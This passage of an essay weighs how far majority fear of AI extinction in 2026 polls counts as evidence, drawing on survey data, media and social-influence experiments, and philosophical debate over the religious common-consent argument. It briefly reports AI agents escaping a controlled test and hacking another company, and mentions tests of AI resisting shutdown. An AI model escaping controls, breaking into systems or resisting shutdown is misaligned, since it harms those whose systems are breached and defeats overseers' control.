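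David Coady (2006) and Jennifer Lackey (2013) reply that choosing whom to believe can itself be a judgement. Suppose two groups of experts disagree about AI, and a voter who can't follow the technical arguments sides with the group that seems more honest. If she picks the right group with probability 0.55, whichever group is right, her answer is some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2, even though she adds no new argument about AI.

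The voter passes Goldman's test because she is more likely to side with the worried experts when they are right, so this does not refute the test. Coady and Lackey show that a person can pass it without having an opinion about AI independent of the experts'. Many people who look like mere followers may have chosen which experts to side with in this way.

The Politico poll offers slight evidence of such a judgement, since most respondents took a view on whether AI leaders' warnings were sincere. But most of them can only have judged from the same interviews and headlines. If a confident manner on television won over one viewer, it probably won over many, so their choices are correlated too and the limit on shared evidence applies again. Sincerity is also a poor test of accuracy, since a sincere person can be mistaken. Coady and Lackey are right in principle, but their argument doesn't lend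 much support to the danger hypothesis without evidence that ordinary people are good at telling which experts are right.

### One watcher against two

The majority would not always be the best guide even if all judgements were perfectly independent. *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) describes an island whose fishermen want to know whether there are sharks in the water. There are sharks 10% of the time. Three watchers stand on three hills with equally good views. If there are sharks, each watcher independently has a 5% chance of seeing a fin. If there are none, nobody sees a fin. One day, one watcher sees a fin and the other two do not.

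The majority reports no sharks, but there are certainly sharks. All three watchers are equally competent, and each judgement is sensible on its own, since a watcher who has seen nothing is right to think sharks unlikely. Majority voting fails here because a sighting is far stronger evidence than a failure to see anything. Lahno proves that whenever one answer carries more weight than the other, there is some number n for which n people giving the weightier answer should prevail over n + 1 people giving the other.

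His example has no false sightings, and he notes that it still works if they are rare enough, but they must be very rare. If each watcher mistakes a wave for a fin one time in a thousand, the probability of sharks given the same reports is about 0.83. At one time in a hundred, it is only about 0.34, and the fishermen should think the majority is probably right, though they have more reason to worry than before.

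When the public is asked about AI, a "no" may well be stronger evidence than a "yes". Surveys about other threats suggest that "yes" answers to this kind of question are common and unreliable. With a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.70, even a 60% majority answering "yes" would be evidence against the danger.

Some people may still know something that most others do not, like the watcher who saw the fin. An engineer might have found a specific way for an AI system to escape its controls, or a safeguard that works. In the poll, the engineer's answer would count the same as that of someone who had never thought about the matter.

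## How much news, films and other people shape the answers

Politico began polling on September 13, when the dangers of AI were hard to avoid in the news. Over the summer OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In early September a researcher quit Anthropic and, as Landymore recounts, accused it of "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together.

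The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on September 20, had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many people also have little experience of their own with AI to weigh against the news. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 26% of Americans said they never used AI tools and another 17% said they used them less than once a month.

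Pollsters choose to ask about extinction when it is in the news, so the published figures probably overstate how worried people are in an ordinary month. Quinnipiac University Poll said its September survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings.

American news and politics can't be the whole explanation, because Politico asked the same question in five other countries on the same days and got similar results. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country. Americans stood out mainly in choosing "almost certain" more often (17%, against a six-country average of 12%). But Canadians and Germans could read about the same resignation and break-in, so the similar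 results aren't six independent pieces of evidence.

### Questions asked more than once

Measuring how much the news added requires asking the same question before and after it. Our World in Data points out that such data on AI are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. The 27% Jain reported in June 2026 and Politico's 63% in September come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend. Even one changed word can matter. YouGov found 41% concerned in early 2026 that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question wasn't about AI in particular.

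However, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The table shows those results alongside answers to two broader questions about AI that other pollsters ask repeatedly.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% in November–December | 37% in March, 43% in June | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
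| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | | 31% | 39% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov (2023) survey of 20,810 adults on April 3. Twelve days earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern that November, and a year later the share was down to 36%, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. The ten-point fall is about five times the standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

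AI systems improved a great deal over those twenty months. If people had been judging the danger by what AI could do, concern would probably have risen. The fall is easier to explain if their answers depended on how much they had recently heard about extinction. Or people may have relaxed after using chatbots for two years without any disaster. That would be a response to evidence, though rather weak evidence about much more capable systems.

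General dislike of AI doesn't explain the fall either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% the next summer, and then hardly moved for three years. So concern about extinction fell while general unease stayed level. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) did find a dip and a recovery, but the recovery was strongest among adults under 30, who had also become much more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs.

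In YouGov (2025), concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June. Each survey had a margin of error of roughly four points, which makes the margin on the difference nearly six, so the six-point rise is only just larger than would be expected from chance.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the liberal share had risen by 19 points and the conservative share had fallen by one. If everyone had weighed the same news in the same way, the two groups should have moved together. Perhaps people increasingly take their view of AI from politicians they already support. Blaze Media notes that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence in September and that President Trump rejected the idea. Party loyalty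 would then be another common cause, further reducing the number of separate judgements. But liberals could also have reasoned that AI is more dangerous under a president who opposes restraining it, while conservatives who trust Trump would see no cause for alarm in his policy.

None of this isolates the effect of September's news. Two broader poll questions come closer, and the answers to both changed little. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. People may come to fear extinction without changing their minds about their daily lives, so these results can't rule out a sudden scare, but they make it less likely that one week of headlines produced most of the 63%.

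### What reading a warning does

Experiments can go beyond the correlations found in surveys and show whether news causes concern about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a combined 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

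The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, presented this as an answer to critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" but accepts the result.

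The more important result for the Politico poll is that a few headlines can change people's answers. The participants could not check what they read, so the same headlines would presumably have changed their answers just as much if AI were harmless. Any evidence of AI risk in alarm caused by news must therefore come from the events themselves and journalists' decisions to report them.

An effect measured just after reading may also fade, and warnings about extinction don't always persuade. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public involved in governing AI, argue that such warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily. However,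 mobilisation requires more than belief, since most of the voters in Jain's survey who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a priority.

Most people don't seem to be deferring to the heads of AI companies, either. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in them. But people often believe a source they distrust when it admits something against its own interest, as they might believe a used-car dealer who says the brakes are bad.

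YouGov's spring survey gives reason to suspect that many people adopted the insiders' conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction begins with the claim that AI will surpass humans at almost everything. Yet only 34% of respondents thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. A public that expects so little progress has not accepted that claim. Some respondents may have reached the conclusion for another reason, such as the possibility that terrorists could use AI to design a weapon, which doesn't require AI to surpass humans at most things.

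### The Terminator

People who dismiss the fear of AI often attribute it to films, especially *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. If they are right, the poll is weaker evidence, because a scriptwriter in 1984 had no information about the systems companies are building now.

Suppose a fifth of the public would say "yes" because of films, whether or not AI is dangerous, and everyone else would say "yes" with probability 0.70 if it is dangerous and 0.60 if it isn't. Across the whole public, those probabilities become 0.76 and 0.68. The likelihood ratio of one "yes" falls from 1.17 to 1.12, so a "yes" is weaker but still positive evidence that AI is dangerous.

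Films alone don't explain the recent alarm well, because they came too early. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) tracks answers to a question that asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 32 years after *The Terminator* came out, only 5% picked "robots/artificial intelligence", even though the word "robots" might have reminded them of the film. The share was 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% over the next 15 months, and AI was the only threat on the list to gain. During those months, ChatGPT was released and the Center for AI Safety published a statement, endorsed by senior figures in the field, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

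YouGov also found that only 17% of Britons thought first of an apocalypse when AI came up, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, more Americans worried about humans misusing AI than about machines acting on their own, the opposite of what one would expect if films were the main source of their fears.

Films may still have made the news more persuasive. A reader of the 2023 statement who had already seen machines exterminate people in a film might have found the warning easier to imagine, and so easier to believe. The press encourages this connection. YouGov, for example, illustrated its own article with a picture credited to Tri-Star Pictures, the studio that released *Terminator 2*. If films mainly strengthen the effect of news, we cannot attribute a separate share of the 63% to them.

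### When people see one another's answers

Apart from news and films, people also influence each other. Laboratory studies of this influence usually ask for numerical estimates, because the experimenter can check their accuracy.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in one year. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither. When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups' collective estimates did not become noticeably more accurate.

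A small example shows how that can happen. The true figure is 100, and three people guess 60, 80 and 130. Their average is 90. Now suppose that in each round everyone moves halfway towards the average:

| Round | Guesses | Average | Does the range include 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60, 80, 130 | 90 | Yes |
| 1 | 75, 85, 110 | 90 | Yes |
| 2 | 82.5, 87.5, 100 | 90 | Only at its edge |
| 3 | 86.25, 88.75, 95 | 90 | No |

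The average individual error has dropped from 30 to 10, so each person has gained from listening, but the group's average is as far from the truth as before. Someone who sees only the last round will find three people in close agreement and may well trust them more than if they had seen only the first, although the truth now lies outside the range of the guesses.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online and had groups of 40 estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. In decentralised networks, everyone was connected to four others and saw the average of their answers. After two rounds of revision, these groups' average estimates became more accurate.

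They improved because people with better first guesses tended to revise less. In the example, suppose the person who guessed 80 doesn't move, the one who guessed 130 moves halfway to the average, and the one who guessed 60 moves all the way. The guesses are then 80, 110 and 90, and their average is 93.3, which is closer to 100. When everyone moves by the same fraction, as in the table, the average stays the same. Becker and colleagues' groups were also more than three times as large as the Zurich ones, which would make a modest improvement easier to detect.

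They also tested centralised networks, in which everyone could see the same person's estimate. These groups moved towards that estimate, and became more accurate only if it pulled them towards the truth.

Public opinion on AI resembles the centralised network more closely. Millions of people hear from the same few executives and researchers but have almost no audience themselves. Conversation among friends is more decentralised, but it would improve the public's judgement only if people who were right about AI were also harder to sway. That is plausible for calorie estimates, since someone who has counted calories for years will trust her own guess. On extinction, an engineer with good evidence may be hard to sway, but so may a man who is certain that God will end the world, or one who has decided never to worry about computers.

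A published majority can also influence later answers. Politico's poll result was in the news after September 16, and some of the people who answered Quinnipiac's poll later that month had probably seen it. The later poll is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the earlier one, even if nobody took part in both.

### Would the news have been as alarming if AI were safe?

Learning something from the news is no sign that it is false. Critics of the majority often cite the sources of its belief as a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold a belief without assuming that it is true. But nearly everyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer also learned it from other people. A poll on smoking would count very few separate judgements, mostly those of the researchers, and the majority would still be right, because the researchers had evidence and the public learned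 of it through reports.

Alarming coverage of AI is evidence of danger only if it would have been less likely without one. In the earlier example of a single news source, the probability of alarming coverage was 0.9 if the danger was real and 0.6 if it was not. Those figures were invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but some facts help in judging how far apart they are.

The strongest reason to expect a gap is that some of the coverage reported real events, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems. If developers could reliably control their AI systems, such break-ins would be rarer, and journalists would have fewer to report. But a break-in is better evidence of poor control than of a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

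The British figures also suggest that a famous person's warning is not enough to alarm the public. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Two years later, still only 5% of Britons counted AI among the top three threats. The share rose when people could try a capable system and many specialists were voicing concern.

However, a company chief who says his product might kill everyone makes a good news story whether or not he is right. The American series is also consistent with coverage that responds more to statements than to the danger itself. Concern was higher just after an open letter in 2023 than at the end of 2024, when the systems were more powerful and their makers had not solved the problem of controlling them.

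News reporting weakens the evidence it passes on, even when it is usually accurate. Suppose insiders would warn the public with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. Suppose also that coverage is alarming with probability 0.9 if they warn and 0.3 if they don't, since journalists sometimes miss a warning and sometimes find alarm elsewhere. A warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Alarming coverage has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the danger is real and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.3.

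A poll of people who have only read the coverage can have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.3. If a reader had heard none of the warnings and gave the danger hypothesis a probability of 0.2, a ratio of 1.3 would raise that probability only to about 0.25.

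## The argument from common consent in religion and philosophy

Philosophers debated how much evidence a majority's belief provides long before opinion polls existed, and their usual example was belief in gods. In *Consensus Gentium* (Latin for "agreement of the peoples"), Kelly (2011) traces the common consent argument as far back as Plato's *Laws*, where a character says that all mankind, Greeks and barbarians alike, believe in the gods. The most influential version comes from *On the Nature of the Gods*, a dialogue by the Roman statesman Cicero.

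One of Cicero's speakers observes that people believe in gods whatever their education, customs or laws. Marcus William Hunt explains in *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God* (2022) that custom seems a poor explanation for such a constant belief, because customs vary by place and change over time. The speaker concludes that the belief is innate, and also that it must be true, since he assumes that nature would not deceive everyone. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Cicero gives a simpler explanation, that people believe in gods because gods often appear to them. Meierding (1998) adds in *The Consensus Gentium Argument* that Cicero was also impressed because he thought belief in the gods had grown stronger over time.

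### Objections from Locke, Hume and Mill

John Locke rejected the claim that people have an innate idea of God. Paul Edwards's *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* (1967) sets out Locke's two objections. Locke denied that the belief was universal, since there had been atheists in antiquity and travellers had reported whole nations with no notion of God. He also denied that a universal idea must be innate, since everyone has ideas of the sun and heat but gets them from experience.

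The example of the sun is a problem for Cicero's speaker but not for believers in general. People everywhere believe in the sun because there is one. If people everywhere had come to believe in God through experience, their agreement would be better evidence than if they would have believed regardless of what they experienced.

Meierding reports David Hume's point that nearly all early religion was polytheistic. Most people in the ancient world would therefore have favoured many gods over one. Anyone who cites ancient opinion in support of a single God has to explain why the ancients were right that there are gods but wrong about how many.

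Some defenders replied by discounting the exceptions. The seventeenth-century philosopher Pierre Gassendi called atheists "intellectual monstrosities" or "freaks of nature", and the nineteenth-century theologian Charles Hodge thought that danger or approaching death would quickly end their unbelief. Edwards objects that if defenders keep their claim however people respond, it is no longer a claim about what people believe.

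John Stuart Mill granted "a certain presumption of the truth of any opinion held by many human minds", which a critic must rebut by naming "some other real or possible cause" of the opinion's popularity. But he also wrote that other people's opinions have little weight for a thinker, because they are only "second-hand evidence". He thought they should lead her to find the reasons that convinced everyone else and judge those reasons for herself.

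The two remarks are compatible, because second-hand evidence is still evidence and may be all that people have if they can't assess the reasons directly. Mill criticized the appeal to innate belief more severely. The only ground he could find for trusting an innate belief in God was that God made the human mind and would not deceive it, which assumes the existence of God that the argument was supposed to prove.

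Kelly gives two historical reasons why the argument lost favour. As unbelief became more visible in Western Europe, appeals to a consensus that God exists sounded increasingly weak. Philosophers also associated the argument with innate ideas, and dropped both together. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, adds that philosophers since the Enlightenment have expected people to think for themselves and have undervalued other people's testimony. None of this refutes the weaker claim that widespread belief in a claim is some evidence for it.

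### Kelly's revival of the argument

Kelly defends the weaker claim with everyday examples. If he thinks the recycling truck comes tomorrow, but sees that all his neighbours have put their bins out this morning, he should change his mind. Kelly gives two reasons why other people's beliefs can count as evidence.

Other people often have evidence that we lack. The neighbours may have read a notice that Kelly missed. If they are generally competent, he can use their belief as a proxy for what the notice said without reading it himself.

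Other people's beliefs are also a check on one's own reasoning. Someone who has seen all the evidence may still have misjudged it, and if others drew a different conclusion from the same evidence, that is a sign that she did. Kelly thinks Mill overlooked this use of other people's beliefs. Thinkers make mistakes too, Kelly argues, and should want to know about them.

Kelly argues that a shared belief can be evidence even if nobody had a good reason to hold it at first, in reply to the objection that belief can't create evidence from nothing. In Kelly's example, several people each work through a calculation alone and happen to make the same mistake. When they compare answers, each should become more confident, because their agreement is real evidence, though misleading.

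### Best explanations and the answer 138

Kelly treats the step from "most people believe it" to "it is probably true" as an inference to the best explanation. The step is justified only if the belief's truth is part of the best explanation of why people hold it. For example, if ten people separately work out a difficult sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all made the same mistake.

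Suppose one of the ten gets a different answer from the other nine. If the nine worked separately, she should usually accept their answer of 138, even if she is the best mathematician in the group. But if only one of the nine calculated it and the other eight copied him, directly or indirectly, being outnumbered "counts for nothing", and she should give 138 only the weight of one person's answer.

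Some invented figures show how much this matters. Say that she gets 90% of such problems right and each of the others gets 60% right, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten plausible numbers. She gets 142 and the other nine get 138. If she starts with no preference between the two numbers, the odds on 138 against 142 are as follows:

| How the others reached 138 | Odds |
|---|---|
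| Nine worked separately | Over 400 million to 1 for 138 |
| Two worked separately and seven copied | 5 to 2 for 138 |
| One worked it out and eight copied | 6 to 1 for 142 |

Two independent calculations are enough to outweigh hers, although she is much more reliable than either person who made them. The copiers, like the followers of Goldman's guru, add nothing in any row.

In another of Kelly's examples, he hates a butler and frames him for a crime. He plants the evidence so skilfully that everyone else reasonably believes the butler is guilty. But Kelly should give their agreement no weight, because he knows what produced it. A belief can therefore be reasonable and widespread and still be no evidence for someone who knows how it arose.

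### A modest conclusion

Kelly argues only that widespread belief in God might be significant evidence for God's existence, which other evidence could outweigh. An atheist could accept this and still think that the suffering in the world is stronger evidence against God. Matheson's *The Common Consent Argument* sets out a more ambitious version, in which the prevalence of belief in God can make that belief rational, provided that no rival explanation of its prevalence is at least as good and no other evidence defeats it.

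The modest conclusion holds even if the majority is less well informed than the minority. Kelly imagines two people who estimate the share of black marbles in an urn. Suppose the first sees ten draws, seven of them black, and the second sees six different draws, two of them black. The first has better evidence for her estimate of 70%, but she should still lower it when she hears the second person's estimate. Pooling all 16 draws gives nine black marbles, or 56%.

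He also cites the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where the studio audience's most popular answer was right 91% of the time, while friends chosen by contestants for their knowledge were right about 65% of the time. The gap may be partly due to contestants asking the audience easier questions. In both examples, people contribute evidence or knowledge they acquired separately.

Religious belief mostly did not spread that way, because people acquire religion from parents, teachers and neighbours. Kelly considers this the best objection to the argument. He points out that nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

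Kelly replies that religious belief did not spread entirely by copying. Peoples who had little contact with one another arrived at recognisably religious beliefs. Believers also have their whole lives to change their minds, and most do not. Children learn from adults that 2 + 2 = 4, but its truth helps to explain why it continues to seem true to them. Kelly admits that the persistence of religious belief is much less impressive than this. Anyone who thinks that most believers never examine their religion will give that persistence little weight.

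Kelly also has doubts about the premise that most people believe in God. Christians and Muslims may not mean the same being by "God", and some people who sincerely profess a religion may not fully believe it. At funerals, for instance, believers often behave much as one would expect unbelievers to. He thinks the premise is true, but he calls his discussion "quite inconclusive" and says settling the matter would require work on what names refer to and what counts as believing something. Polls on AI raise similar doubts about what respondents mean and how firmly they believe it.

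### Other defences

Meierding gave the argument a Bayesian form. He compares how probable it is that most people would believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing being if one existed with how probable it is if none did. Such a being could make itself known by answering prayers or by giving people the belief directly, so a believing majority should be more probable if it exists. Meierding suggests a probability of 0.3 if the being exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.75.

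The weak point is the 0.1 probability of a believing majority if there is no God. Meierding thinks false belief in God would tend to die out, because prayers would go unanswered and tribes that waited for divine help would lose to those that helped themselves. Others have argued that religion holds societies together whether or not it is true. If so, a believing majority would be quite probable without a God. Meierding objects that theorists devised this explanation knowing that religion was widespread, so nobody should use it to estimate how widespread religion would be.

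He is right that one shouldn't set a likelihood by looking at the result. For the same reason, a reader of the Politico poll shouldn't choose a false-alarm rate because it fits the 63%. But his rule allows evidence that researchers gather separately, such as experiments on how readily people see intention in accidental events.

Meierding also tries figures more favourable to critics, with four hypotheses: a benevolent all-powerful God, one that is not benevolent, lesser gods only, and no gods. Here the probability of a believing majority is 0.9 if there is a benevolent God and 0.4 if there are no gods. The probability of a benevolent God still rises, but only from 0.25 to 0.38.

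Linda Zagzebski starts from self-trust. As Marcus Hunt explains this kind of argument, people can't step outside their own minds to check whether their reason and senses are reliable, so they have to trust them unless they want to doubt everything. Someone with no reason to think her own mind is special should trust other people's minds in the same way. The fact that other people believe something is then some evidence for it, and the evidence gets stronger as more people believe it.

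This is a good reason not to dismiss strangers' beliefs. But it can't justify trusting them more than one trusts oneself on the same question. If someone regards her own guess about the chance of extinction from AI as worthless, this argument gives her no reason to trust other people's guesses. Marcus Hunt also mentions the criticism that many people absorb their religion as children and never apply their own judgement to it.

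He and Braddock also describe an inductive defence. Most beliefs that nearly everyone holds are true, such as that the earth has one moon or that 2 + 2 = 4, so a widespread belief is probably true even if nobody knows why. In American surveys, only a quarter of respondents accepted astrology, and a similar share thought the sun went round the earth. But people have been able to check the answers to most of these questions. Majorities' success on them is weak evidence of how they do on speculative questions, and the public's record on earlier technologies would be a closer comparison for AI.

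### Braddock and the psychology of religion

Braddock makes the most confident recent case for the argument from common consent. He argues for a "High God", a supreme being who created or governs all of reality, rather than the God of any one religion, because more people believe in a High God, about 90% of the world's population by his estimate. His first argument is that such widespread belief is good evidence unless something undermines it, and that nothing does. His second is that such widespread belief would be more surprising if there were no gods than if there were a God who wanted people to know him.

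Braddock answers the objection that believers copy one another by citing the cognitive science of religion, which studies the mental tendencies behind religious belief. Researchers have found that children in different cultures tend to see the natural world as the design of a powerful mind. Braddock infers that belief in a High God comes partly from human nature and has no single source. He also cites a survey of about 1,000 Americans, in which 29% said they believed in God because of the beauty or design of the world, 21% because of their experience of God, and only 7% because they were raised to believe. Braddock allows that people don't always know why they believe something, but these answers do not sound like blind copying.

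A shared human tendency is a common cause of people's beliefs. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are bound to react to the evidence in the same way, their shared judgement counts only once, even if they have never met. If all humans tend to see design in nature, their agreement that nature has a designer may be one judgement repeated billions of times. Kelly therefore thinks the common consent argument would be stronger if people came to believe in God through experience rather than being born with the belief.

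Braddock's two arguments are also in tension. To show that belief in a High God did not spread from a few sources, he needs people to have a strong natural tendency towards it. But a strong tendency would make widespread belief less surprising in a world without gods, which weakens his second argument. He replies that culture decides most of the details and could easily have led people away from a High God. He also replies that a tendency to believe in one is more likely to have evolved if there is a God. This second reply moves the dispute from what people believe to how their minds evolved, and the size of the majority doesn't matter to that question.

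### Debunking explanations and nature spirits

Early debunking explanations of religion treated it as meeting a need. Sigmund Freud traced belief in God to a wish for a protecting father, and Karl Marx saw religion as consolation for hardship. Scientists have since proposed that people are too ready to detect agents, meaning beings that act on purpose. Mistaking a snake for a stick can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so evolution would favour people who saw too many agents over those who saw too few. People with this bias might come to believe in unseen spirits.

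Kelly thinks a debunking explanation doesn't need evidence behind it to weaken the argument, since a plausible rival is enough to reduce the support that a widespread belief provides. Meierding's figures for the probability of a believing majority, 0.3 if God exists and 0.1 if not, can illustrate this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people have some mental tendency that would produce a believing majority with probability 0.9, whether or not God exists. The probability of a believing majority is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 if God exists and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 if not. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2.

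Defenders can respond by challenging the rival explanation. If they show that the chance of such a tendency is only 10%, the two probabilities become 0.36 and 0.18, and the ratio rises to 2. Kelly points out that a critic who relies on a particular debunking explanation is open to this response, and he doesn't find Freud's explanation very plausible. The calculation also qualifies Mill's first remark, since naming another possible cause weakens the presumption in favour of a popular belief but doesn't necessarily remove it.

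Braddock questions a different assumption, that the tendency would be equally likely with or without God. If God designed human minds, a tendency to believe in him might be how he makes himself known. In reply, Matheson quotes Jason Marsh's argument that readiness to detect agents does not lead to one God in particular. It would probably produce a great variety of religious beliefs, most of them false, so it would be an odd tool for God to choose.

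Tiddy Smith's work makes that variety a serious problem for believers. In a passage that Braddock quotes, Smith objects that belief in God spread by word of mouth, and often through conquest and forced conversion, so the number of believers is weak evidence. In 2020 he published a parallel argument for nature spirits, such as the spirits of rivers or mountains. If agreement is valuable because it arises independently, it strongly supports belief in nature spirits. Edwards reports that even Charles Darwin and the anthropologist E. B. Tylor, who denied that all peoples believe in God, accepted that belief in unseen spiritual agencies seemed to be universal among the societies they called less civilised.

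A believer in God who relies on the independence of isolated peoples would then have to accept that there is evidence for river spirits too. She could, since Kelly's modest conclusion allows for real but weak evidence. Most people would sooner conclude that isolated peoples share a tendency to see agents where there are none. But if that tendency explains belief in river spirits, it probably explains some of the belief in God too. Peoples who did not copy their beliefs from one another may still share a bias.

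William Hunt (2024), a different philosopher from Marcus Hunt, uses the argument outside religion in *Free Will*. He conjectures that a large majority of people believe they and others have free will, and that attempts to disprove free will by reasoning alone either fail or remain questionable. The argument needs the second conjecture because a sound disproof would reduce the prior to zero, and no likelihood ratio could then raise it. The danger hypothesis meets the same requirement, since nobody has proved that AI cannot cause extinction.

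Free will differs from God and AI in that everyone directly experiences making choices. A critic can reply that people would have the same experience even if earlier causes settled every choice. If so, nearly everyone would believe in free will whether or not it exists, so their agreement would not be evidence for it.

### How belief in AI danger compares

The religious majority is larger than the one on AI risk, at about 90% of the world by Braddock's figures, compared with 63% of Americans in the Politico poll. Both shares depend on how loosely the belief is stated. Marcus Hunt estimates that 57% of the world believes in the God of Abraham and about 80% in some less specific God.

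A smaller majority can still be good evidence. Matheson imagines hiring a gardener to clear a weedy garden and coming home to find only 60% of the weeds gone. That is disappointing, but the gardener's work is still the best explanation for the missing weeds, because weeds don't disappear by themselves. Likewise, the AI polls might show less alarm than one would expect if the danger were real and still be evidence for it, provided that they would show much less if there were no danger. Answers to survey questions about aliens and acts of God suggest that there could be a good deal of alarm even without a real danger.

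Belief in God has lasted for thousands of years, and Kelly counts its persistence in its favour. Concern about AI is too recent to have shown such persistence, and among Americans it had already faded once by the end of 2024. But because the concern is recent, two of the most common objections to religious consensus do not apply to it. Hardly any adult learned to fear AI as a small child or lives in a country where a conqueror imposed the belief.

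Religious belief again has a better claim to independence than belief in AI risk. Peoples who had no contact with each other formed religious beliefs, whereas the countries that Politico surveyed share much of their news about AI. The variety of AI disasters that respondents expect doesn't show that they formed the belief independently, because people who read the same warning can imagine different disasters.

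Kelly's two reasons for trusting other people's beliefs also apply unevenly to the AI poll. The public can check a reader's reasoning only if it has worked through the same arguments, and few respondents can have done so. Their beliefs are more useful as a proxy for evidence the reader lacks, such as what a nurse or a warehouse worker has seen of how employers use AI, though such experience provides little direct evidence about extinction.

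Freud's debunking explanation of belief in God has no obvious counterpart for belief in AI risk, because few people can find it comforting to think that a machine will kill them. Edwards describes a similar argument by the theologian G. H. Joyce, who thought that people resent having a master and so would not believe in God unless reason compelled them. But unwelcome beliefs can also be false, and the tendency to mistake sticks for snakes produces such beliefs. That tendency evolved long before AI existed, so its strength can't depend on whether AI is dangerous. A believer in God can suggest that God gave people the tendency that leads them to him, but someone who thinks AI is dangerous has no similar reply.

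News coverage is the other main rival explanation for the majority belief. Hoes and Gilardi showed that a few headlines can raise concern, which gives this explanation the kind of independent support that Kelly finds lacking in debunking accounts of religion. But unlike an evolved tendency, coverage can respond to events.

There may never be a test of God's existence that both sides accept. Edwards goes further and says that the question has no experts in the way that physics and dentistry do. Waiting will not settle the danger hypothesis either, but researchers can test some claims that bear on it. They can find out whether AI systems resist being shut down, whether safeguards hold when someone tries to break them, and whether companies keep their promises about safety. A reader who can look at those results has more reason than a student of religion to take Mill's advice and examine the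 evidence first-hand.

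## How past majorities did on technological dangers

A reader who can't tell how many of a poll's respondents formed their views independently can treat the majority as a single source and ask how often past majorities were right about technological dangers. A householder can judge a smoke alarm the same way, without knowing how its parts work together. He only needs to know how often it sounds when there is a fire and how often it sounds when someone has burnt the toast.

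The likelihood ratio of a majority's fear is then

share of real dangers that majorities feared / share of false alarms that majorities feared

A false alarm here means a suspected danger that turned out to be harmless or nearly so, whether or not most people believed in it. This table uses invented figures to show the calculation:

| Illustrative figures | Majority feared it | Majority did not fear it | Total |
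|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 | 10 |

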